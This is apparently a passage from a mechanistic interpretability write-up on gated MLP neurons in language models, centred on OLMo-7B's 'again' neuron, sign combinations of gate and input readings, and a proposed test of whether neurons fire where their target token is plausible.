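Gerstner and Schütze applied the six classes to 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In every model, the median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write along or against a direction they read, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional strengthening neurons. The last layers have fewer neurons that write along or against a direction they read, and those neurons are often of the proportional change or weakening types.

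The details differ between models. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional strengthening neurons. The next layers have almost none, and the share rises again to about 25% between layers 11 and 17. In OLMo models, conditional weakening neurons also become more common after the midpoint, reaching 17% of the neurons in layer 9 of 16 in OLMo-1B.

Cosines close to 1 or −1 almost never occur, so a strengthening neuron usually adds a direction related to the one it reads, not an identical one. For example, it might read "Ireland" and write "Dublin". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons build up such associations, and that the late weakening neurons remove information that the next-token prediction doesn't need. They propose testing both ideas by ablation.

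The second suggestion doesn't fit the weights of the 274 prediction neurons very well. If a neuron removed a token that was no longer needed, the token would have to be present when the neuron fired. But in the 187 of these neurons whose gate is tied to the token, the gate usually opens when the minus-token direction is present, so the neuron removes evidence against the token, which raises the token in the prediction.

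### A pairing that training makes

Oh and colleagues asked whether the match between what a neuron reads and what it writes is learned. They trained ungated GELU models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters on web text, with three runs at each size. They also measured the match in released models.

They started from a neuron's local response, the direction in which a small change to the residual stream would raise the neuron's activation fastest. In an ungated neuron, this direction is w_in times the slope of the activation function, adjusted for the normalization. They averaged the direction over a sample of text and took its inner product with w_out. They call the neuron opposed if the result is negative. When a small change to the stream raises an opposed neuron's activation, the neuron's extra output tends to cancel the change.

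For the re-pairing test, they kept all the input and output weights of a layer but shuffled which output weight belonged to which neuron. They then computed how symmetric the layer's overall response was. Write J for the matrix that gives the change in the layer's output for any small change in its input. The symmetry score is

C(J) = ⟨J, Jᵀ⟩ / ‖J‖²

where ⟨J, Jᵀ⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of J and its transpose, and ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J. The score is 1 if J equals its transpose and −1 if it equals the negative of its transpose. For a single neuron, it is the squared cosine between what the neuron responds to and what it writes, so it is high when the two lie on one line, whether they point the same way or opposite ways.

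In every trained run, the real pairing scored higher than all 999 random re-pairings, while untrained models fell within the random range, so training creates the match. In the middle layers of the largest models, pairs within single neurons account for only about a third of the symmetry. The rest comes from pairs of neurons that each read what the other writes.

The test doesn't show direction, because squaring a cosine removes its sign. The signed measure shows that 83.2% of the neurons in the 405-million-parameter models are opposed, compared with half at initialization. Among the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer, 98.5% are opposed. Oh and colleagues also report that about 95% of all neurons in these models are opposed at the end of training. The difference probably comes from the amount of text used, since a few positions aren't enough to determine the sign for weakly coupled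 neurons.

The neurons become opposed very early in training. In the 405-million-parameter models, 56% of the neurons were opposed after 100 of the 15,470 training steps, and 97% after 1,000. The effect also depends on word order. Small models trained on the same tokens in random order didn't develop strongly opposed neurons. Training on shuffled four-token chunks, with the order inside each chunk intact, produced more than half of the normal effect, and 32-token chunks produced all of it. The neurons therefore become opposed as the models learn dependencies that span a few tokens.

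Oh and colleagues shuffled the output weights partway through training and then continued training. The output weights turned to fit their new input weights, which barely changed. The output weights recovered only partly, but for three of the four points in training at which they tried this, the loss returned to within 0.004 nats of an undisturbed run, so good predictions don't require the exact pairing. The experiment also suggests that the reading weights determine when a neuron fires and the output weight adapts to what is useful in those cases.

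The gradients help to explain this. Ruscio and Thompson point out that the loss gradient of a weight that reads from the residual stream is built from residual-stream vectors, while that of a weight that writes to the stream is built from the loss gradients in the stream. For a neuron in the last layer, we can work out both. Treat the final normalization as fixed, and let p_t and q_t again be the probability that the model gives to token t and the share of similar positions at which t comes next. A step of gradient descent then changes the weights, on average, in proportion to

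- for w_out: activation · Σ_t (q_t − p_t) u_t
- for w_in, if w_out already points along u_t: Swish(x_gate) · (q_t − p_t) · x

Where the activation is positive, the output weight moves toward the tokens that the model under-predicts. When the gate is open, the input weight moves toward residual streams where the model under-predicts t and away from those where it over-predicts t.

If the earlier layers' scores are too extreme, "these" gets too little probability when its score is low and too much when its score is high. Training then moves the input weight toward streams with a low score for "these" and away from those with a high one, which gives the weight a minus-"these" component. The result is a weakening neuron, which would correct over-confidence in both directions. If the earlier scores were not extreme enough, the same formula would produce a strengthening neuron. This argument rests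 on the formulas, not on measurement, but it gives a reason why training might build neurons whose input weights point away from the token they promote.

Actual updates follow these formulas only loosely, because optimizers rescale the steps and contributions from different tokens cancel. Ruscio and Thompson measured how fine-tuning changed the weights of released models. In the weights that read into the MLP and into the attention values, the share of the change in the 50 main directions of the activations was 1.36 times what a random change would give. This is a weak tendency, since even twice the random share would be only 2.4% of the change in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Within the MLP, changes to the gate weights were more concentrated in these directions than changes to the input weights in 10 of 12 comparisons.

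### What the gate changes

In an ungated neuron, the weights are nearly enough to tell whether it is opposed. In Oh and colleagues' 124-million-parameter models, the sign of the inner product of w_in and w_out agreed with the sign measured on text for more than 99% of the neurons. In a gated neuron, the local response has two parts. Leaving out the normalization, it is

Swish(x_gate) · w_in + x_in · Swish′(x_gate) · w_gate

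where Swish′ is the slope of Swish. Because the first part changes sign with the gate value, a neuron whose gate is closed most of the time can have w_in and w_out pointing the same way and still be opposed on average.

This happens on a large scale in OLMo-1B. Measured by weights, 0.5% of the neurons in the first layer are opposed, compared with 99.5% when measured by average response on text. In the first quarter of the layers, the share of neurons with a negative average gate value rose from 18% early in training to 84% at the end, while agreement between the two measures fell from 80% to 17%. When Oh and colleagues left out the contributions from positions with a negative gate reading, agreement rose to at least 90% in every gated model they tested.

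The early "strengthening" layers of gated models may therefore do something other than strengthen on real text. Gerstner and Schütze had found a related pattern in OLMo-7B. Over 20 million tokens, the more closely a neuron's w_in and w_out agreed, the less often its gate reading was positive. So the neurons whose weights look most like strengthening are the most likely to have a closed gate, which reverses their behaviour.

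An average over positions can still be misleading about strong activations. A neuron might weaken slightly at the nine in ten positions where its gate is closed, and strengthen a great deal at the one in ten where the gate is open. Its average response could be positive or negative, but nearly all the examples that researchers look at first would come from positions where the gate is open.

An ungated ReLU neuron with w_in along minus-"these" and w_out along "these" can only raise "these". A gated neuron with the same two weights and an unrelated gate weight can also raise it when the gate is open, but it lowers "these" when the stream points toward that token, because its input reading is then negative. Neuron 30.9996 of OLMo-7B, a weakening neuron, seems to do both. Gerstner and Schütze describe it as lowering odd tokens when they are present and raising common English words when they are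 absent.

The neurons that write against what they read are also mostly in the earlier layers in GPT-2, but mostly in the later layers in gated models. Gerstner and Schütze take this as a warning against applying results from ungated models to newer ones. The 83.2% figure is one such result, so it doesn't mean that five out of six neurons in a gated model such as OLMo-7B write against what they read.

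### Opposed neurons can fire on plausible tokens

The 83.2% does not strengthen the case for implausibility, because an opposed neuron, like a weakening one, may either suppress a plausible token or promote an implausible one. For example, an ungated neuron that reads "these" and writes minus-"these" can have the same cosine between w_in and w_out as one that reads minus-"these" and writes "these".

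The question of plausible tokens hardly applies to most neurons. Oh and colleagues removed each neuron's contribution to the final scores in the 405-million-parameter models, at the positions where the neuron fired most strongly. Only one neuron in twelve moved the scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the two leading tokens, and five out of six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. About seven in ten of all the neurons wrote against the direction that made them fire, passed their output to neurons in later layers, and had little direct effect on the scores.

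Reversing the output weights of the opposed neurons shifted the models' predictions toward common tokens, so the direction of these weights clearly matters. But this isn't evidence that single neurons restore single tokens, because the shift concerns how common a token is and could result from many small changes across the vocabulary.

A further measurement compares opposition with the actual continuation. Oh and colleagues took the strongly coupled, opposed neurons, removed each one in turn, let the later layers respond, and checked what happened to the score of the token that actually came next, relative to the average score:

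| | 405-million-parameter model | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed neurons tested | 381 | 243 |
| Raised the actual next token on average | 167 | 177 |
| Clearly raised it (95% interval above zero) | 40 | 85 |
| Clearly lowered it (95% interval below zero) | 68 | 15 |

In the gated model, OLMo-1B, nearly three quarters of the opposed neurons raised the score of the correct next token on average. In the ungated model, fewer than half did, and more neurons clearly lowered the score than clearly raised it. The averages cover all positions in the sample, so they don't show what happens where a neuron fires most strongly, and the intervals aren't corrected for testing hundreds of neurons at once. Still, a neuron can work against what it reads and raise the correct next token's score, as one would expect if the evidence it cancels was wrong.

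## The "again" neuron of OLMo-7B, worked through

Neuron 31.9634, in the last layer of OLMo-7B, has an output weight close to the unembedding directions of "again", "Again" and a few similar tokens, and both of its reading weights point the other way. The cosine is 0.72 between w_gate and w_in, −0.72 between w_gate and w_out, and −0.85 between w_in and w_out. It is therefore a weakening neuron, and its input and output weights are more strongly opposed than those of the "these" neuron, which have a cosine of −0.58.

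Gerstner and Schütze's February 2026 description of the neuron uses the sign convention used here. Their May 2025 description has the signs of w_in and w_out reversed, so w_out points along minus-"again" and the two reading weights have a cosine of −0.72. Activations that are positive in the 2025 description are therefore negative in the 2026 one. The extremes are 5.12 and −3.48 in 2025 and −5.12 and 3.48 in 2026, which confirms that both descriptions concern the same behaviour. In both, the activation of size 5.12 lowers the score of "again" and the one of size 3.48 raises it.

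### What each hypothesis predicts

If the plausibility hypothesis is right, the neuron's largest positive activations should occur where "again" is a likely next token, for example after "once". If the implausibility hypothesis is right, they should occur where the residual stream makes "again" less likely. For large activations, the neuron's reading weights favour the implausibility hypothesis.

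Because w_gate and w_in are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the two readings to have the same sign most of the time, which would make most activations positive and so raise "again". Both hypotheses depend on this, because both explain when the neuron promotes its target token. If most activations were negative, the neuron would usually lower "again", and neither hypothesis would describe what it normally does.

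### What the neuron did on 20 million tokens

Gerstner and Schütze ran the model on about 20 million tokens of its own training data, counted the four sign combinations and looked at the texts with the strongest activations in each:

| Gate reading | Input reading | Share of positions | Largest activation | Effect on "again" | Strongest texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | lowers it | The next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
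| negative | negative | 17.3% | 1.58 | raises it | "Again" often comes next or would fit, as after "once" |
| positive | positive | under 15% | 3.48 | raises it | No obvious pattern |
| negative | positive | under 15% | smaller than 5.12 in size | lowers it | No obvious pattern |

The last two combinations make up the remaining 15% of positions. The neuron therefore raises "again" at between 17% and 32% of positions and lowers it at the rest. The expectation based on the weights was far off.

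The strongest negative activation comes at the end of a sentence about someone "jumping off the roof of his Los Angeles apartment building", and the next sentence begins with "Meanwhile". Many of the other strong negative activations are also on punctuation. The strongest positive activation is on "door", in a phrase about the part of a doorjamb "where the door" often does something. The next-strongest is on the final "es" of "volcanoes", followed by the token "body". These two positions have no obvious connection to each other or to "again".

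In the texts with two negative readings, by contrast, "again" is often the correct next token, and where it isn't, a reader would often accept it. Gerstner and Schütze report that "again" already ranks high there before the last MLP. When the gate reading is slightly negative, the neuron reinforces a token that the stream already makes likely, although its weights look like those of a neuron that restores a token the stream has made less likely.

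### Why the two readings disagree so often

The angle between the gate and input weights gives a baseline for the 67.7% share. Their cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees. If the residual stream pointed in every direction equally often, the two readings would have opposite signs at 44/180 of positions, or about 24%. Half of these, about 12% of all positions, would have a positive gate reading and a negative input reading. The observed share is more than five times as large, so the residual streams of real text are far from evenly spread over the directions that this neuron reads.

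The simplest explanation is an offset. In nearly every text, the residual stream probably contains some component that pushes the input reading down and the gate reading up. The input reading is negative at 85% of positions (67.7% plus 17.3%), and "again" can't be a plausible next word at that many. So although w_in points mostly along minus-"again", a negative input reading doesn't always mean that the stream favours "again".

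The offset need not be large. If each reading is normally distributed and the two have a correlation of 0.72, as the cosine would suggest, then an average input reading about one standard deviation below zero and an average gate reading about one above it reproduce both shares in the table. This fits two numbers with two adjustable averages, so it shows only that an offset of this size would be enough. If the model is right, almost all of the remaining 15% of positions should have two positive readings. Anyone could check both this prediction and the averages in the OLMo-7B activation records that Gerstner has put online.

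If there is such an offset, a reading of zero is not neutral. The activation's sign still determines whether the neuron raises or lowers "again". But to learn what the stream contains about "again", we have to compare the reading with its usual value at other positions, as with the logit lens.

The neuron's effect may also need to be measured from its usual activation rather than from zero. If the neuron slightly lowers the score of "again" at most positions, the rest of the model could have learned to compensate by scoring "again" slightly higher everywhere. An activation near zero would then favour "again" compared with the usual state, and a positive activation of 1.58 would differ from the usual activation by more than 1.58. Whether this happens depends on the neuron's average activation and on how the rest of the model was trained around it.

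### The parts of the weights that have nothing to do with "again"

An offset can push the two readings apart only because the reading weights differ. Their differences lie mostly outside the "again" direction. Take w_out as that direction and scale all the weights to length one. Each reading weight then splits into a part along w_out and a part perpendicular to it:

w_gate = −0.72 w_out + 0.69 g

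w_in = −0.85 w_out + 0.52 h

where g and h are directions of length one, perpendicular to w_out. About 52% of the squared length of w_gate and 73% of that of w_in lies along w_out. The shared minus-"again" part accounts for 0.62 of the cosine of 0.72 between the reading weights. Only 0.10 comes from g and h, whose cosine with each other is 0.28.

Let s be the component of the stream along w_out, so that s is positive when the stream favours "again". Let p be its component along g and q its component along h. The readings are then

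x_gate = −0.72 s + 0.69 p

x_in = −0.85 s + 0.52 q

The following invented values show what these formulas allow:

| s ("again") | p | q | Gate reading | Input reading | Activation | What the neuron does to "again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 2.17 | 2.56 | 4.98 | restores it |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −2.17 | −2.56 | 0.57 | reinforces it |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.66 | −0.59 | −0.26 | restrains it |
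| −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.05 | −0.35 | −0.28 | rules it out |

In the first two rows, the stream contains nothing along g or h and the readings agree. In the third, the stream favours "again", which makes the input reading negative, but a large component along g opens the gate anyway. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) described a similar case when they inferred from the weights that the neuron lowers "again" where the stream contains information both for and against it. The fourth row has the same combination of signs and nearly the same activation, but the stream counts against "again". We therefore can't tell from the signs of the readings alone whether the neuron is restraining a plausible token or ruling out an implausible one.

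If we ignore the curve of Swish, the activation is the product of the two readings, so we can work out which streams would produce the strongest activations. For a stream of a given length, the product is most negative when the stream lies along w_gate − w_in, with both weights scaled to length one. The minus-"again" parts nearly cancel in this difference, and its cosine with w_out is only 0.18. The product is most positive when the stream lies along w_gate + w_in or in the opposite direction. The minus-"again" parts add up in this sum, and its cosine with w_out is −0.85.

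So a strong activation with opposite readings needs almost no evidence about "again" in either direction, while one with matching readings usually needs a good deal of it. This may be why the texts before "meanwhile" and "instead" form a clear pattern that Gerstner and Schütze could not obviously connect with "again". The pattern may come from g and h. An easy check would be to remove the part of each reading weight that lies along w_out and list the tokens that the remainder favours. If g favoured linking adverbs in general, the gate would be responding to the kind of word that comes next.

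The same reasoning makes the texts with two positive readings more puzzling. According to the weights, the stream there should point along minus-"again", yet nothing in the texts seems to count against the word. But it is unclear what a reader could have noticed, because "again" is an unlikely next word at almost every position in ordinary text. A passage where the model represents evidence against "again" may look no different from one where it represents no such evidence. Human inspection is much better at finding where a word fits than at detecting this kind of evidence.

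### How a nearly closed gate lets "again" through

The largest activation with two negative readings is 1.58, less than half the largest with two positive readings. If we ranked all of the neuron's positive activations together, the texts on "door" and "volcanoes" would come first, and the texts on "once" might never appear. We could easily dismiss an activation of 1.58 through a closed gate as noise.

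The input reading behind it must be large, however. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so an activation of 1.58 with a negative gate reading requires

|x_in| ≥ 1.58 / 0.28 ≈ 5.7

This minimum applies only if the gate reading is −1.28, where Swish is lowest. With a gate reading of −0.5, the input reading would have to be about −8.4, and with a gate reading of −4, about −22. If the gate reading at the position with the activation of 1.58 were −1.28, reversing the signs of both the gate and input readings would raise the activation to about 5.7, larger than any the neuron reached in the sample.

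In 2025, Gerstner and Schütze described "again" as weakly present in the stream at such positions. This is compatible with an input reading of −5.7, because a direction can make up a small part of the stream and still produce a reading that is exceptional for the neuron. The normalized stream has 4,096 entries with a root mean square of 1, so its length is 64. If w_in had length one, a reading of −5.7 would need a cosine of only −0.09 between the stream and w_in.

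The limit on Swish also helps to explain why these texts are so easy to interpret. Because the gate's output is so small, the largest activations require very large negative input readings. Choosing the texts with the largest activations is therefore close to choosing the positions where the stream lies furthest along "again", as measured by w_in. When the gate is open, its output has no such limit, and a text can enter the list because the stream has a large component along g.

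Strong evidence for "again" does not by itself produce a large activation, though, because it also closes the gate. With p and q at zero and reading weights of equal length, the activation peaks at about 0.57 when s is about 3, then falls to about 0.29 when s is 6 and 0.05 when s is 10. For the activation to reach 1.58, either w_in must be almost three times as long as w_gate, or something outside the "again" direction must keep the gate from closing fully. In the second case, the neuron would reinforce "again" most in particular contexts where the word is a candidate, rather than wherever the stream's evidence for it is strongest. That would be useful if the earlier layers gave "again" too little probability in those contexts, but the formula doesn't show whether they do.

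A small activation can also change the prediction more than a large one, because the same change in score matters more for a token that is already in contention. To illustrate this, assume that an activation of 1 changes the score of "again" by 0.3, and invent a probability for "again" before the neuron acts:

| Text | Activation | Probability of "again" without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
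| "where the door" | 3.48 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| A text ending in "once" | 1.58 | 30% | 41% |
| The sentence before "Meanwhile" | −5.12 | 5% | 1.1% |

By these numbers, the neuron's strongest promotion of "again" barely changes the token's probability, while its weaker promotion after "once" changes it by 11 percentage points. The size of an activation is therefore a poor guide to how much the neuron affects the model's predictions. Kong and colleagues give a broader reason not to ignore the closed-gate cases. Removing only the negative gate values of a few neurons harmed the grammar of the models they studied.

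### Two explanations for the strong activations

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) offered a hypothesis about what the neuron might be for in each of the two combinations with an open gate.

For the texts where "meanwhile" or "instead" comes next, they suggested that the neuron keeps the model from predicting the similar word "again". All three words can open a sentence and link it to the one before. If the stream indicates that a linking adverb comes next, the model could easily give some probability to "Again" too, and lowering that probability would leave more for "Meanwhile". The neuron would then be restraining a plausible competitor, in the terms used earlier.

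Lowering the score of "again" would improve the prediction only if the model over-predicted it at these positions without the neuron. That the text continues with "Meanwhile" is weak evidence of over-prediction, because even if 5% were the right probability for "Again", another word, such as "Meanwhile", would follow most of the time. Testing for over-prediction requires comparing the model's probability for "Again" without the neuron with how often "Again" follows over many such positions, and neither description reports that frequency.

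The explanation also accounts for only a small share of the positions where the readings have these signs. Those make up two thirds of all positions, and linking adverbs are much rarer than that. At most of these positions, the negative activation probably comes from the offset, not from a choice between adverbs. A neuron could still be useful when its activation is extreme and do very little in its usual state. In their 2026 description, Gerstner and Schütze note the adverbs but no longer propose that the neuron separates them from "again".

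Their second explanation covers the texts with two positive readings. Because the directions of unrelated concepts overlap, a text about doors or volcanoes might produce a stream that happens to point along minus-"again". The neuron would then correct this by adding some of the "again" direction back. The harmful connections that Transformer Circuits Thread found in a tiny model's weights had a similar origin.

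The benefit at each position would be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accidental trace lowers the probability of "again" to 0.005% in contexts where it follows 0.05% of the time. Raising the token's score by 1 would reduce the average loss there by about 0.0004 nats. Such a small benefit is compatible with the idea, because no single neuron has to do much in a model with 352,256 of them. But the gradient toward building a neuron that corrects such a small error would also be weak.

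A more serious problem is that the explanation predicts texts with no visible connection to "again" or to each other. The two strongest texts fit this description, but so would the texts of a neuron that responded to an unrecognized concept or did nothing useful at these positions. Supporting the explanation would require showing that "again" comes next at these positions more often than the model would predict without the neuron. Since "again" is so rare there, this would take a very large number of positions.

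### Does the neuron fire when "again" is plausible?

The answer depends on the sign combination. When both readings are negative and the activation is large, "again" is plausible by nearly every measure: it often comes next, it would usually make sense to a reader, and it already ranks high before the neuron acts. This is good evidence for the plausibility hypothesis, even though the gate is nearly closed in this combination. The weights didn't show how often each combination occurs. The reinforcing combination occurs at 17% of positions, more often than the restoring one, which occurs at 15% at most.

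When both readings are positive, the neuron probably fires where "again" is implausible by its prior score. This follows almost entirely from the direction of the reading weights, so the texts provide little further evidence for it. They also don't show that the context contained any evidence against "again", which the implausibility hypothesis requires. In the most common combination, an open gate and a negative input reading, the neuron lowers the score of "again" rather than promoting it. It remains unclear whether the neuron is then lowering a plausible "again" or ruling out an implausible one.

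So the plausibility hypothesis has clear support in one weak and less frequent combination. Neither hypothesis has clear support in the strong ones. If we described the neuron by its largest activations alone, the best description might mention "again" only as the word whose score changes.

Gerstner and Schütze also inspected only the 16 texts with the strongest activations in each combination. About 3.5 million positions in the sample have two negative readings, so the 16 texts represent roughly one in 200,000 of these. "Again" must be a poor continuation at most of the others, because it can't be plausible at one position in six. The link with "again" was observed among the strongest activations, and we don't know how far down the ranking it extends. We also have no count of how many of the 16 texts continue with "again", or of how often the neuron fails to promote "again" where the word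 does follow.

Human readers judged whether the texts formed a pattern, but they already knew from the weights to look for "again". That made it easier to notice connections with that word than with other concepts. A fairer test would mix this neuron's top texts with those of other last-layer neurons, remove the labels, and check whether readers can pick out the "again" contexts.

Gerstner and Schütze selected this unusual neuron in the same way as the "review" and "well" neurons, expecting it to be easy to interpret. If three sign combinations are hard to explain even in the clearest example, less clear neurons will probably be harder to explain. But one neuron can't show how often weakening neurons reinforce a plausible token through a nearly closed gate.

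Neither description includes an ablation of this neuron, so the claim that it helps the model predict "again" after "once" is based on the direction of its output weight and the sign of its activation. Nobody has measured whether the prediction gets worse without it.

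## Testing the hypotheses on running text

Most of what researchers know about when neurons fire comes from running a model on a large body of text, ranking the positions by a neuron's activation, and reading the top-ranked texts for a common pattern. Neuroscope, a website that Neel Nanda released in 2022, shows such lists for the neurons of many older models. These lists are of limited use for testing the hypotheses because a single list mixes the sign combinations of a gated neuron. Even separate lists for each combination would show only positions where the neuron fires, so they couldn't show how often it doesn't fire where its target token is plausible.

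### One list for each sign combination

Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to deal with the first weakness. They ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts sampled at random from Dolma, the model's public training data. They kept at most the first 1,024 tokens of each text, slightly more than 20 million tokens in all. For every neuron, they counted how often each sign combination occurred. Within each combination, they recorded the average and the 16 most extreme values of the gate reading, the Swish of that reading, the input reading and the activation. Each text can appear only once in a list of extreme values, so one repetitive document can't fill it.

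The run took about five days on a single A100 GPU. The website shows only a few neurons, but the data cover all 352,256, and producing a page for another takes less than a minute. By June 2026, Gerstner had also published activation data for Gemma-2-2B.

The separate lists for the gate and input readings are useful here because the argument for implausibility is about those readings, and a ranking by activation shows only their product. The positions with the largest gate readings show what opens the gate, whatever the input reading is.

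Separate lists are necessary because activations are small when the gate is closed. To produce an activation of the same size, the input reading must be more than six times as large when the gate reading is negative as when it is 2. In a single ranking, closed-gate texts would rank too low to be listed, however regular their pattern. Gerstner and Schütze note that a tool like Neuroscope would have missed the clearest texts of the "again" neuron for this reason.

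For other neurons, listing only positive activations may miss more than ignoring closed gates does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined the gated neurons of Gemma 3 4B and found that strong activations split about equally between positive and negative input readings, nearly always with an open gate. A list of the largest positive activations therefore leaves out about half of a typical neuron's strong activity. This result covers only strong activations. Oh and colleagues found that most neurons in the early layers of OLMo-1B have a negative gate reading on average over all positions.

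### Top examples that mislead

Sixteen examples per combination still come from the extreme end of the activation range, and the neuron may respond to something else at moderate activations. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from a vision model. The images that activate one feature most strongly reliably contain a tennis ball. At lower activations, the images mostly show green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often with no visible ball. Someone who looked only at the top images would conclude that the feature detects balls. Similarly, a neuron whose top texts are ones where "again" is likely to come next might respond at moderate levels to any context where an adverb is likely.

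To catch this, researchers can also read examples from the middle of the range. OpenAI's Neuron viewer, a tool for GPT-2 small, groups its examples by quantile, from the top 0.1% of activations down to the bottom 50%. Other methods widen the range only a little. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes one that stores a feature's 1,000 strongest activations and draws 15 of them at random. For a gated neuron, it would make sense to draw examples from each quantile within each sign combination. GLUScope as published doesn't do this, but Gerstner has since added a dataset of "sampled activations" for Gemma-2-2B, whose name suggests that it goes beyond the extremes.

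A neuron's top examples also depend on the text they are drawn from. The classic demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which studied an older model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The paper calls each of these numbers a neuron, but they are not MLP neurons. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

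Two annotators then read lists of ten sentences without knowing whether each list was a top list or a random one. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top lists for neurons, compared with 14% of the random lists. But they also found one in 82% of the top lists for random directions, which there is no reason to expect the model to use. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain these results partly by the geometry of the vectors. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and sentences close together in the space resemble each other, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will have something in common.

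Neurons with a target token may be less prone to this illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a neuron that predicts one token should behave consistently in different contexts, and reports that the texts that most activated each neuron it studied came from at least two parts of a mixed corpus. I find this persuasive about which token such a neuron promotes, but much less so about when it fires, because a neuron could promote "again" in every kind of text and still respond to a different cue in each. The study also left activations below the top range to later work.

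### "Plausible when it fires" and "fires when plausible"

A top list can at best show that the target token is usually plausible when the neuron fires. For a rare token, this is very different from showing that the neuron usually fires when the token is plausible. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a text has a million positions, "again" is plausible at 1,000 of them, and two neurons both have "again" as their target token:

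| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Fires where "again" is plausible (1,000 positions) | 180 | 900 |
| Fires elsewhere (999,000 positions) | 20 | 9,990 |
| Share of its firings where "again" is plausible | 90% | 8% |
| Share of plausible positions where it fires | 18% | 90% |

When neuron A fires, "again" is nearly always plausible, but A doesn't fire in most of the places where "again" is plausible. Neuron B fires in nearly all of those places, but more than 90% of its firings are elsewhere. The firing rate where "again" is plausible is about 9,000 times the rate where it isn't for A, and about 90 times for B, so comparing these rates alone would support the plausibility hypothesis for both neurons.

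Their top lists could look identical. If B's activations are strongest where "again" is plausible, the word will be plausible in all of its first 16 texts, and even in all of its first 900. A reader could not discover the other 9,990 firings.

A single score can be just as misleading. Accuracy, the share of positions where "the neuron fires" agrees with "'again' is plausible", is 99.0% for neuron B, but it would be 99.9% for a neuron that never fires. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested many such scores by making a correct explanation either too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Accuracy did badly on both tests because most positions have neither the concept nor an activation, and these dominate the score. Several other scores failed one test. Ordinary correlation passed both when the positions were a uniform random sample.

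However, correlation failed the test for broad explanations when half of the sample consisted of top activations, with 25 examples from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. With the invented numbers, for example, neuron A doesn't fire at 820 of the positions where "again" is plausible, so "fires where 'again' is plausible" is too broad a description. But 25 random positions from a million would include one of the 820 only about 2% of the time, so the sample would almost never contain evidence against the description.

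### A test that bins positions by plausibility

The closest published precedent is Miller and Neo's study of the "an" neuron, *We found an neuron in GPT-2* (2023). They grouped positions by that neuron's activation. They did the same for the five neurons that most exclusively match a single token, and found a strong relation between activation and prediction for each. Grouping by activation shows how plausible the token is when the neuron fires. To find out whether the neuron fires when the token is plausible, we need to group positions by plausibility instead.

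No published work has tested these hypotheses on running text for a gated neuron. Gerstner and Schütze recorded the readings and separated the sign combinations, and *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared activations before target tokens with activations elsewhere. The rest of the design below is a proposal.

1. Run the model on text from several sources. At each position, record the gate reading, the input reading, the activation, the current token and the next token. GLUScope's data can't replace this step, because they contain only counts, averages and extremes, but recording a single neuron is much less work than recording all of them.
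2. At each position, record two measures of the target token's plausibility that don't use the neuron's own model. One is whether the token actually comes next. The other is the probability that a different language model gives it, which stands in for a reader's judgement.
3. Sort the positions into bins by the second model's probability. For a rare token, most bins should span a factor of ten, for example 0.01% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%.
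4. In each bin, calculate the share of positions in each sign combination and the average activation within each combination. A single average for the whole bin could be near zero because large positive and negative activations cancel.
5. Repeat the comparison among positions with the same current token.
6. Repeat it with other target tokens of similar frequency.

The second model must divide text into the same tokens as the first. For OLMo-7B, a Pythia model would be convenient because both use essentially the same tokenizer. We can check the bins against the actual next tokens. The bins are accurate if "again" comes next at about 4% of the positions where the second model gives it a probability of about 4%.

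The fifth step applies the test with "Once" at the start of a story, described earlier, to every current token. *Universal Neurons* offers a way to measure how much the current token explains. Let a be the activation and β the share of positions with a given label, such as "the current token is 'once'". The label then explains this share of the activation's variance:

1 − [(1 − β) · Var(a without the label) + β · Var(a with the label)] / Var(a)

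Among the neurons in GPT-2 medium that recur across training runs, the most common family responds to one particular current token, and these neurons are mostly in the first two layers. The same test with the labels shifted by one position found other neurons that respond to the previous token, most often in layers 4 to 6. A careful test would therefore control for both the current and the previous token. For rare words, β is tiny, so a label may explain little of the overall variance even if the neuron fires every time the label applies. It therefore also helps to compare the neuron's average activation with and without the label.

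The sixth step deals with word frequency and related words. If the "again" neuron's activation rises just as much with the plausibility of "later" or "instead", the neuron responds to an expected adverb, and "again" is only the word it affects most. Comparing tokens of similar frequency matters because a rare token has far fewer positions in each bin, so its averages are noisier.

The most informative bins contain the fewest positions. Suppose "again" has a probability above 10% at one position in 10,000. A sample of 20 million tokens would contain 2,000 such positions, and dividing them among four sign combinations and many current tokens would leave only a handful in most groups. The test therefore needs either more text overall or extra text selected for positions where "again" is a plausible next token, with the averages weighted to correct for the selection. Positions in the same document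 also resemble each other, so the error bars should come from resampling whole documents.

### What each hypothesis predicts

For a neuron whose output weight points toward its target token, the explanations predict different curves:

| Explanation | Positive activation as the target token becomes more plausible |
|---|---|
| Plausibility hypothesis | Rises, and is highest in the top bins |
| Implausibility hypothesis | Is highest where the context counts against the token, and falls from there |
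| The neuron acts where the token is uncertain | Rises, peaks in the middle bins and falls again |
| The neuron responds to something else | Any shape, but the pattern disappears once we control for the current token and related words |

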